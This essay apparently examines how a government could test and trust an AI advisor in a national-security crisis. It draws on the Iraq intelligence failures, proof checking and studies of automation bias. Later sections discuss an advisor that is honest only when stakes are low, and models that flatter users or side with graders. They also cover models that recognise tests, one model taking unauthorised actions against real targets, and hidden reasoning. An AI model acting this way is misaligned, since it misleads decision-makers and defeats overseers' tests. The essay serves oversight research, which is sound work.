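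### Which premises to check first

Suppose the advice has 20 premises, one of them is false, and the staff have time to check five. If they pick the five at random, they have a 25% chance of finding the false one.

Some premises matter much more than others. To find out which, an official can run the advisor again with one premise in its file replaced by its opposite and see how the forecasts change. If mobilising would cost 12% as much as an invasion, it is worth doing when it lowers the risk of invasion by more than 12 percentage points.

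| Premise reversed | Risk if the government does nothing | Risk if it mobilises | Reduction | Still worth mobilising? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 10% | 20 points | yes |
| A second division has arrived | 26% | 9% | 17 points | yes |
| Ammunition has reached the border | 12% | 6% | 6 points | no |
| Armies rarely attack a mobilised defender | 30% | 28% | 2 points | no |

The staff can leave the second division for later. If only four of the 20 premises would reverse the advice if false, the staff can try to check all four, starting with those that are most doubtful and quickest to settle. A satellite can look for the ammunition within hours, but 48 hours is probably too short for a new study of deterrence.

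It still makes sense to use the fifth check on a premise picked at random. The staff choose the other four using the advisor's forecasts and their own suspicions, so they could miss an error that neither points to.

If a check shows that a fact behind the advice is false, the argument for the advice fails, but the advice may still be right. The neighbour might attack even if there is no ammunition at the border. The prime minister would have to rely on whatever other evidence she had.

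### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In October 2002, five months before the United States invaded Iraq, American intelligence agencies gave policymakers their assessment of Iraq's weapons. Most judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, and the agencies also reported that it had biological and chemical weapons. After the invasion, inspectors found no such nuclear programme, no biological weapons and no substantial stocks of chemical weapons. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, from an inquiry ordered by the president, describes how the agencies reached these judgments.

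The nuclear judgment depended mainly on the premise that Iraq was buying high-strength aluminium tubes for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. The CIA believed this, and the army's experts on conventional weapons supported it by advising that the tubes were a poor choice for rockets, partly because the walls were too thick. But the tubes had exactly the same dimensions, including wall thickness, as those in a rocket Iraq had declared to international inspectors in 1996. The Department of Energy had published the dimensions in August 2001, but the army's two rocket analysts said they did not know them.

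In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, which would have been an easy way to check whether Iraq's aluminum tubes were for rockets or centrifuges. The agency turned the idea down because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. That judgment was the most important premise in the case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program.

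The Department of Energy, which had the government's main experts on nuclear technology, thought the tubes were more likely for rockets. It calculated that Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges of this size to make one weapon a year. Iraq was trying to buy enough tubes for at least 100,000, and no country had ever pursued a bomb with so many machines. The October estimate treated Iraq's willingness to pay up to $17.50 a tube as a sign of high priority, but when the department checked the price, an American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for tubes made to a looser standard.

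The department still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It relied on other evidence, which the commission found very thin. The department's analyst later admitted that it had not wanted to disagree just before a war. The State Department's intelligence bureau was the only agency to reject the overall nuclear judgment. A leader should therefore ask experts about the premise they know best, and not assume that they are equally reliable about the conclusion.

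### Forged documents and a false witness

The Department of Energy also relied partly on reports that Iraq had agreed to buy uranium from Niger. In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome documents about the supposed deal. The State Department's intelligence bureau soon warned that they might be fake, but the CIA did not examine them properly for months. In January 2003 President Bush told Congress that Iraq had recently sought uranium in Africa.

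When the International Atomic Energy Agency received copies, it saw at once that they were forgeries. They contained misspelled words, forged signatures and wrong official titles. One referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. Anyone with a calendar could check that date without knowing anything about uranium. The CIA withdrew its reports on the deal in April 2003, after the invasion had begun.

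The case that Iraq had biological weapons rested largely on an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who claimed that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile factories. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed almost 100 reports to the Americans, who could not question him themselves. The Pentagon's human intelligence service distributed the reports but considered it the analysts' job to decide whether he was credible. The analysts based that decision mainly on whether his story was detailed and technically plausible. A language model can easily produce an account that passes both tests.

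Satellite images showed a wall across the route that Curveball's mobile factories supposedly took. Analysts discounted this and suggested that Iraq might have built a temporary wall to deceive them. Three other people seemed to confirm the story, with one report each. Officials had already warned that one of the three was a fabricator, but nobody had withdrawn that person's report, and it went into the October estimate. The CIA did not withdraw Curveball's own reports until May 2004.

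The commission did not blame the agencies for suspecting Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War they had discovered that Iraq had hidden its nuclear programme well and had been much closer to a bomb than they thought. The mistake was to let a reasonable suspicion become an assumption that nobody tested. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story and took it as support for the centrifuge theory. If any answer would have supported the theory, the answer Iraq gave was no evidence for it. An official can guard against this by asking, before a check, which result would count against the premise.

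A Senate inquiry reached a similar verdict in 2004, finding that the October estimate's conclusions were overstated or went beyond the underlying reports, according to PBS NewsHour's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004). Warnings also failed to reach policymakers. The Arms Control Association's *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES* notes that some later reports left out the State Department bureau's doubts about Niger. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments, but officials could still overstate those judgments in public. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel*, Senator Jay Rockefeller accused the administration of repeatedly presenting unsubstantiated intelligence as fact.

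Better checks would have removed the tubes, the Niger deal and Curveball from the case, which should have greatly lowered the agencies' confidence. But the checks would not have proved that Iraq had no weapons. Only a handful of Saddam Hussein's closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to stop work and destroy stocks, and the commission thought doubts would have remained even if an American spy had reached one of those advisers.

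### When a few checks are enough

Passing a check is good evidence for a claim only if the claim would probably have failed the check if it were false. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out what this means for a person who questions an AI system about something she could not have produced herself. They borrow their approach from interactive proofs, a part of computer science in which a weak verifier questions a prover with unlimited computing power.

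In their main example, an AI system claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser writes down every requirement, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. She then repeatedly picks one at random and compares it with the records. Suppose there are 100 requirements. If the schedule has a conflict, each pick has at least a 1% chance of hitting it, whatever the AI system says in its defence. If the organiser carries out each check correctly 90% of the time, a bad schedule passes one check with a probability of at most

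1 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.991

To get the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%, she needs 332 checks, the smallest n for which 0.991ⁿ is less than 0.05. She would do better to go through the whole list twice.

A few checks can be enough if each one can detect an error anywhere. Multiplying two large grids of numbers (matrices) by hand is slow, but checking someone else's answer can be quick. The checker picks a random row of zeros and ones, multiplies it through the two original grids and then through the claimed answer, and compares the results. If the answer is wrong anywhere, the results differ at least half the time. Five such tests would miss a wrong answer only about 3% of the time, even allowing for a small chance of human error in each. Zhang and colleagues compare this with a person who does the whole multiplication and, they assume, makes a mistake 6% of the time, so the lowest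 limit they can guarantee for that person's error rate is 6%.

More checks also give a tired reviewer more chances to reject a true claim. In another of their examples, each check catches at least 80% of false claims, and the reviewer makes slightly more mistakes as the review goes on. A review of 2 to 11 checks then keeps false acceptances below 10% and false rejections below 20%.

These guarantees need several conditions. A railway timetable for the mobilisation could meet them, but the recommendation to mobilise does not.

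| Condition | "The timetable has no conflicts" | "The country should mobilise" |
|---|---|---|
| The claim has a definite truth value | yes | no, it depends partly on contested values |
| Each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim | yes, with random picks from a complete list | no, nobody can list every way the advice could be wrong |
| The records are correct | officials can inspect the track | the neighbour may have planted some |
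| The reviewer's error rate has a known limit | officials could measure it in trials | unknown for judgments about a foreign leader |

Zhang and colleagues say their guarantees do not cover contested judgments or questions for which the evidence is unavailable. They also warn that an average error rate is not enough, because an AI system could present accurate information in a way that makes mistakes more likely.

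Without suitable checks, surviving a round of questions may be very weak evidence that advice is right. The paper reports simulations in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers. On hard science questions, Haiku accepted 67% of the right answers and 15% of the wrong ones. On a much harder exam, it accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval was no longer a sign that an answer was right. No people took part, and Haiku did not follow a fixed list of checks. But officials who question an advisor about matters beyond their knowledge could be in the same position.

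### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematicians now accept results from AI that very few people could follow. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all hold at once. Two days later the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that he had not verified the proof but that it was safe to consider the hypothesis false.

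Fortnow had good reason to accept the proof. It came with a version in Lean, a language in which a program checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Anthropic released its own proof, and two computer scientists posted simpler ones. Quanta Magazine reports that Lean also gave mathematicians confidence in OpenAI's September result that the equations for fluid flow can break down.

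People still have to check what the program has proved. Bill Gasarch points out in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that someone may translate a theorem into Lean incorrectly, so that Lean verifies the wrong theorem. Checking the translation is a much smaller job than checking the proof. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), Szeider compared the Lean statement with the intended result within a day of the announcement. He did not judge the proof, but he found the statement correct, though slightly weaker than the theorem in OpenAI's paper.

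People have also long trusted proofs they have not followed. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow admits that he has given up on fully understanding several famous human-written proofs and trusts their authors and other readers instead. Lean replaces some of that trust with a check that anyone can repeat.

Strategy has no equivalent of Lean, because it has no agreed starting points and no fixed rules for deriving "the country should mobilise" from them. It would also be hard to write out everything the advice takes for granted, as it is even in mathematics. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) describes a step so obvious that an earlier account of the proof had left it out, yet it was very complicated to write in Lean. An argument for mobilising also leaves out assumptions that seem obvious, such as that the neighbour's generals will obey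 their president, and some of them may be false.

A government could still have a program check parts of the advice, such as the timetable or the arithmetic. In 1942 such a program would have confirmed Lindemann's multiplication, but it would not have helped Churchill judge German morale.

### True premises and bad advice

Even if every premise on the list is true, the advisor may have left others out. Suppose 20 facts bear on whether the neighbour will attack. Ten each double the odds and the other ten each halve them, so together they leave the odds unchanged. The prime minister starts at even odds, and the advisor mentions only five of the facts that point to an attack. Even if her staff check all five and find nothing wrong, she will multiply her odds by 32 and think an attack 97% likely.

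The advisor does not have to intend this. In the experiment by Herdagdelen and colleagues, an agent that made an honest case for one of two defensible options usually got its way. The staff should therefore spend some time looking for facts that are not on the list. They could ask another model, or an analyst who has not seen the advice, what they would expect to see if the neighbour were only holding an exercise.

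Repetition can mislead in a similar way. The WMD Commission noted that frequent reports on the same subject in the president's daily briefing made claims seem confirmed, even when the reports all came from one source. The staff should write the source next to each premise. If 12 of the 20 premises depend on the same intercepted message and it was forged, all 12 could be false.

The conclusion may also not follow from the premises. In 2002 every American agency correctly agreed that Iraq could use the aluminium tubes in centrifuges. Many analysts treated this as evidence that Iraq intended to. But the tubes fitted a known rocket exactly and would have made poor centrifuges, so the better inference was that they were for rockets.

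A true statement can also matter less in practice than it seems to. Szeider calculates that OpenAI's new algorithm beats trying every possibility only if the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions, far more than any computer could store. A minister who learned only that the Exponential Time Hypothesis was false might wrongly conclude that computers could now solve such puzzles faster.

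### Reasons that did not produce the advice

The staff take their list of premises from the advisor's own explanation, which may not describe how it reached its advice. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one of the answers. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Explanations that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so length was not a sign that an explanation was complete.

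Both models date from early 2025. But when Li, Wang and colleagues told reasoning models to ignore later events, those models also seem to have used information that they left out of their explanations.

In mathematics, if Lean accepts a proof, the theorem is true however the model found it. Zhang and colleagues likewise want people to be able to check the argument without knowing what went on inside the model. But the premises for mobilising do not prove that it is the right choice, so the prime minister also has to trust the advisor's judgment in weighing them. If the advisor's real reasons were different from the ones it gave, her staff have checked the wrong ones.

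The staff can test a stated reason the way they could test the effect of a deadline, with repeated runs that differ in one fact. Suppose the advisor gives the ammunition at the border as its main reason for mobilising. If it recommends mobilising in 17 of 20 runs with the original file, and in 16 of 20 when the file says that the trains carried grain, the ammunition probably had little effect on the advice. The staff can then remove other items from the file one at a time. If the advisor recommends mobilising in only 5 of 20 runs when they remove a newspaper editorial calling for mobilisation, they have found that the editorial influenced the advice, although the advisor did not give it as a reason and it should not have counted for much.

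## Could an advisor pass every test and still mislead when it matters?

When the staff rerun the advisor with one fact changed, they assume that it treats a trial like a real request. Forecasting tournaments and calibration audits depend on a similar assumption, that an advisor will behave in a crisis as it does on ordinary questions. But an advisor could be honest on ordinary questions and still be dishonest in a crisis.

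Imagine two equally skilled advisors. One always reports its best estimate. The other does so when little depends on the answer, but in a great decision it reports whatever number will bring about the result it favours. Bayes' rule gives the prime minister's odds that she has the first advisor and not the second:

odds after the record = odds before × P(record, if always honest) ÷ P(record, if honest only when stakes are low)

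On low-stakes questions the two advisors give the same forecasts, so the two probabilities are equal and cancel out. If she starts at odds of 19 to 1, she stays there no matter how many of these forecasts she sees.

The record does rule out an advisor with no skill. Oddly, this makes the dangerous advisor more likely than before.

| Advisor | Probability before the record | Could it produce a long, accurate record? | Probability after |
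|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled and always honest | 57% | yes | 95% |
| Skilled, honest only when stakes are low | 3% | yes | 5% |
| Unskilled | 40% | almost never | about 0% |

A 5% chance that the advisor is lying need not stop a leader from mobilising. If the advisor is honest, mobilising lowers the risk of invasion by 20 percentage points. Suppose mobilising raises the risk by 2 points if the advisor is lying. On average, mobilising then lowers the risk by 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 2 = 18.9 points. If mobilising is itself 12% as bad as an invasion, it is worth doing unless the chance of deception exceeds about 36%.

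But the advice is itself evidence about whether the advisor is honest. Suppose an honest advisor would recommend mobilising in only one in ten such crises, and a deceptive one would always recommend it. Hearing the recommendation then lowers her odds that the advisor is honest from 19:1 to 1.9:1. That is a 34% chance of deception, and mobilising is barely worth it. Deception is a bigger worry when an honest advisor would rarely give the same advice.

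A record that includes some larger decisions helps more. Suppose the second advisor is equally likely to start lying at any of five levels of stakes, from by-elections up to war. If officials can confirm that it was honest at the first four, the chance of deception falls from 5% to about 1%. That remaining 1% is the chance that it would lie only about war, where there are too few cases to score.

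### Pleasing the grader

An advisor could do similar harm without any hidden plan, because reinforcement learning teaches it to give answers that get high scores. A forecasting tournament scores answers against what happens, so the advisor does best there by being accurate. But when the prime minister judges its answers, the same advisor may tell her what she wants to hear, even though its tournament record is as good as an honest advisor's.

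AI companies have already released models that flatter people. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had started to endorse users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with users. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release.

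In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the model more, so a leader's satisfaction with an advisor is poor evidence that its advice is good. Models also overstate the quality of their own work. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, notes that current systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as playing down problems in their work.

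It is hard to tell whether a model is pleasing its grader or doing what its users want, because the two usually call for the same behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated them by training two copies of a model on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewarded one style of computer code and the developer's leadership preferred another. The second copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The measure is

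grader gap = how often the first copy uses the first style − how often the second copy does

If the first copy uses the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points and the model is following the grader. A model that followed the developer would have a negative gap.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The gap tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones. When they set the developer against the user instead, the gap stayed near zero. They also tested honesty with a task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could not finish without using it. The documents described a grader that rewarded either finishing or admitting failure, and this difference affected the late version's honesty much more than the early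 version's.

The method also worked on a model whose habits the researchers knew. Training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat for reward widened its gap on one coding style from 33 to 86 points. But o3 is an old model, and users never had access to these versions of it. The experiment shows what this kind of training can do, but it doesn't measure how often today's advisors would side with a grader against a leader.

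Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* mentions the researcher Ajeya Cotra's distinction between a "sycophant", which roughly means an AI that seeks approval, and a "schemer", which behaves well for now because that serves some other aim. A sycophant is easier to catch because it flatters on small matters too. The staff could give the advisor the border file with two cover notes, one saying that the prime minister leans towards mobilising and the other that she leans towards waiting. If the advisor puts the risk of doing nothing at 34% with the first note and 22% with the second, her view is affecting the estimate, and the staff should keep her view out of the file. A schemer might give the same estimate both times.

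### When a model suspects a test

A model can behave differently in tests only if it has some way to recognise them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

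A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits, in which an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity looked for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. The investigator found strong signs in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts and 36% of Claude Opus 5.5's. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much.

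A model's belief that it is being tested could make its behaviour worse as well as better. In an AISI security test of an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, testers had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

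A model that suspects it is being tested may be wrong. The 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 can tell tests from real use, because it might suspect a test just as often in real use. An advisor could even mistake a real border crisis for an exercise and give reckless advice.

Newer models did better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have been more aware of being tested. A government choosing an advisor would have the same difficulty interpreting a good result.

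### Is there any sign of such an advisor?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls harmful behaviour that appears only in some situations "context-dependent misalignment". The second advisor's behaviour would fall into this category. Anthropic rates the expected harm from severe, undiscovered cases as low, but acknowledges that models may be aware of tests more often than it believes, and that some forms of this behaviour may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic's overall rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low".

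Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing.

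Limited ability is little comfort to a government that wants the most capable advisor it can get. In an earlier review, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, and was more confident of this because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks of use are good evidence against a model that misbehaves everywhere, but weak evidence against one that would mislead only a head of government in a crisis.

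Good conduct in tests is hard to interpret for the same reason. Suppose a government gives two advisors a set of routine tasks, and one cheats in half of them and the other in 1%. The government has good reason to reject the first. The second advisor's result is less informative, because an advisor that saved its dishonesty for important decisions could score just as well.

No current evidence shows an advisor passing every test and then misleading when it matters. Researchers have found a lot of misconduct, but mostly on ordinary tasks, where an advisor waiting to mislead on a major decision would have behaved well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts after Claude models had broken into outside systems in four tests. The search, which targeted contact with the internet rather than misleading advice,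 found no other case as severe.

It is also not obvious why training would produce such a narrow habit. Developers do not reward models for misleading prime ministers, so the habit would have to come from a broader aim the model had picked up. The two-advisor argument also applies to people. After about twenty years of friendship, Churchill still had no proof that Lindemann would be honest about the bombing of Germany, yet governments cannot do without advisors.

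This is a fair reply, and it affects the prime minister's starting odds against deception. If she starts at 999 to 1 instead of 19 to 1, a recommendation that cuts her odds tenfold still leaves the chance of deception at only 1%. But the lack of known cases cannot justify such long odds by itself, because an advisor of this kind would show no sign of deception before its first major decision.

### What could tell the two advisors apart

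Evidence can change the odds between the two advisors only if it would probably look different for each. One source of such evidence is a test that the advisor cannot tell from real use. Suppose the deceptive advisor recognises half of the tests and behaves well in those, but misleads in the rest, and officials catch it whenever it misleads. If the tests are independent, passing five of them multiplies the odds in favour of honesty by 2⁵, or 32. If it recognises 96% of the tests, passing five multiplies the odds by only about 1.2.

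Officials therefore need to know how realistic their tests are. They could mix test files with real requests and ask another model to tell which are which. If it does no better than chance, that is some sign that the advisor could not tell them apart either. Realistic tests are feasible for trade talks or border patrols, but a convincing fake mobilisation would need several days of invented news and satellite images that fit together. If the advisor does mislead someone in a test, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating this as important evidence even if its reasoning mentions a simulation.

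Researchers can also inspect the numbers that a model computes while it produces an answer. Unlike a track record, this could provide evidence about the specific advice in front of the prime minister. Suppose a detector flags 80% of deceptive answers and 5% of honest ones. If the chance of deception was 5% beforehand, a flag would raise it to 46% and no flag would lower it to about 1%. The weak point is the 80%, which researchers can measure on models they have trained to deceive, but which might not hold for a model that became deceptive in some other way, because that model might look different inside.

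Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise in which four teams examined a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit its graders' biases and to conceal that it did so. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the hidden aim, but the fourth, which could only question the model, did not. Inspection can therefore find something that questioning misses, at least when the investigators know there may be something to find.

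Training records would show what the graders rewarded, such as whether answers that agreed with the user scored higher. Højmark and colleagues recommend testing versions of the model saved during training, because a growing tendency to side with the grader may be visible before the model learns to behave well in tests. Records with no sign that graders rewarded bad behavior would be better evidence against flattery than against scheming, because the same rewards could produce either an honest advisor or one that behaves well only while someone is grading it.

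Most governments could not see these records today. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish some information about training because it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its conclusions. A prime minister with 48 hours to decide cannot arrange such an inspection, so her government would have to make one a condition of adopting the advisor.

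## Do decision-makers rely on AI advice in proportion to its quality?

Suppose the government has inspected how developers trained its AI advisor and scored the advisor's forecasts, and the results are good. These checks are wasted if the prime minister ignores the advisor anyway. They may do harm if they lead her to trust it on subjects where it has no track record.

Psychologists often measure reliance by asking people for an estimate, showing them advice and letting them revise. The weight they give to the advice is

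(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If the general staff expect 20 battalions near the border next Friday, the advisor says 30, and the staff settle on 26, the weight is 0.6. When neither side has a consistent bias and their errors are unrelated, the best weight is

staff's error variance ÷ (staff's error variance + advisor's error variance)

If the staff are typically wrong by 6 battalions and the advisor by 3, the staff should have moved 36 ÷ (36 + 9) = 0.8 of the way towards the advisor's estimate, to 28. In most experiments people move only about a third of the way towards advice. Officials as overconfident as those in Friedman's survey would probably move too little as well.

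### Too little trust and too much

In a 2015 study, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had participants choose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's future forecasts or a person's. The forecasts were about questions such as how well business students would do. Before choosing, some participants watched the model make forecasts, while others watched a person, both, or neither. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the person. The researchers called this algorithm aversion, and found that people lose confidence faster in a model than in a person who makes the same mistake. This is a problem for any leader who studies an advisor's track record, because even a perfectly calibrated advisor will be wrong on 30% of the forecasts it makes with 70% confidence.

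Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite in 2019. Their participants gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from people. Unlike Dietvorst's participants, they had not watched the algorithm make mistakes. But professionals who worked on American national security gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary people did, which made their judgments less accurate.

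People can also trust AI advice too much. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning problems, many with a tempting wrong answer. Some could consult a chatbot secretly instructed to be right on some problems and confidently wrong on others. In the first experiment, compared with having no chatbot, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical acceptance "cognitive surrender". Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) adds that access to the chatbot made people more confident, although about half of its answers were wrong.

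Using the chatbot was still not a bad bet. If it is right a share *a* of the time, the average change in accuracy is

25a − 15(1 − a)

which is positive whenever *a* is above 37.5%. At 50%, people gain 5 points. They could have gained much more by rejecting the wrong answers, which a little thought would have exposed.

In the third experiment, half of the participants received a small bonus for each right answer and immediate feedback on their answers. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, this raised the share of faulty advice that people rejected from 20% to 42%. A prime minister has a strong incentive to be right, but she rarely gets quick feedback and cannot check her advisor's estimates by thinking harder.

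### Soldiers, cadets and senior officers

Both kinds of mistake have killed people in war. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews relied on a system that misidentified friendly aircraft as enemy missiles, and three airmen died. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes misread a computer system that had correctly tracked an Iranian airliner, and they shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board.

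*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. In the experiment, 9,000 adults in nine countries had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side. They then saw a suggestion, randomly right or wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. These figures include switches to both right and wrong answers, so they show how readily people followed the AI but not whether they should have.

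In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the civilians.

Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the difference. But the cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of their practice answers right against 52% for the civilians, which is close to chance. People who can see the answer for themselves have less reason to switch. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues controlled for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The civilians also took part three years earlier, in 2022. Defense One (2026) quotes Horowitz as saying that the cadets' training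 is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

The cadets also changed more of their answers when they were told that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested (8.5%) than when they were told it was still being tested (4.6%). The civilians changed about the same share either way. The advice was no more accurate when the adviser was described as well tested, so a government that describes its adviser this way has to make sure the description is true.

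Serving soldiers may be more suspicious of AI advice at first. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a copy of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the AI system, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) asks whether people behave differently when they know researchers are watching.

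*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of the officers closest to strategic decisions, senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. They rated how far they would trust various hypothetical AI technologies in a large war. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technologies and 0.59 for the least precise. Trust was also higher when humans kept some control and international rules applied. The officers said that quality mattered to them, but they did not have to act on any advice.

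No head of government took part in these experiments. Horowitz and Kahn defend testing the public partly because fairly junior personnel, not White House officials, identify aircraft. By the same reasoning, their results apply less to White House officials. A leader has more than ten seconds to decide, a staff who can object, and perhaps a long career of trusting her own judgment.

The results from national security professionals and Israeli soldiers suggest that such people will distrust a new AI advisor at first. That distrust may fade if the advisor does well. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. A leader could therefore underuse a good advisor in its first year and stop checking it by its fifth, much as Churchill seems not to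 have tested Lindemann's figures in 1942.

### A simulated crisis over Taiwan

*How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a workshop at the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The organisers offered participants an imaginary AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain their likely consequences. They immediately wanted to know more about the system and why it made its recommendations. They also wanted to compare its advice with that of the human experts at the table, so the assistant slowed the discussion.

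Hill and Blair cite this workshop as evidence that leaders hesitate to act on AI advice. But the participants were experts on technology and the region, and the AI assistant was imaginary. Their hesitation was also reasonable, because the assistant had no track record. The workshop doesn't show what they would have done if the assistant had come with two years of scored forecasts.

One participant compared having an AI system in the room to having Henry Kissinger there. Chivvis and Kavanagh worry that analysts might not dare to contradict it, especially when time is short. They also expect the ministry that owns the system to gain influence, which would favour defence ministries because they have the most money to build one. They think leaders' earlier experience with the system could decide whether it helps or harms.

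### What should the leader see?

Showing her explanations can increase her trust in bad advice as well as good. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. More detail also made the Israeli personnel more willing to accept the AI's information, but that experiment did not test whether they became better at spotting its mistakes.

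Stating the AI's uncertainty has worked better. In an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024), 404 people answered medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and were more often right. Confidence scores alone may not improve decisions, though. Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that showing a model's confidence helped people judge when to trust it but did not make their final decisions more accurate. They suggested that, for accuracy to improve, people also need to know something the model does not.

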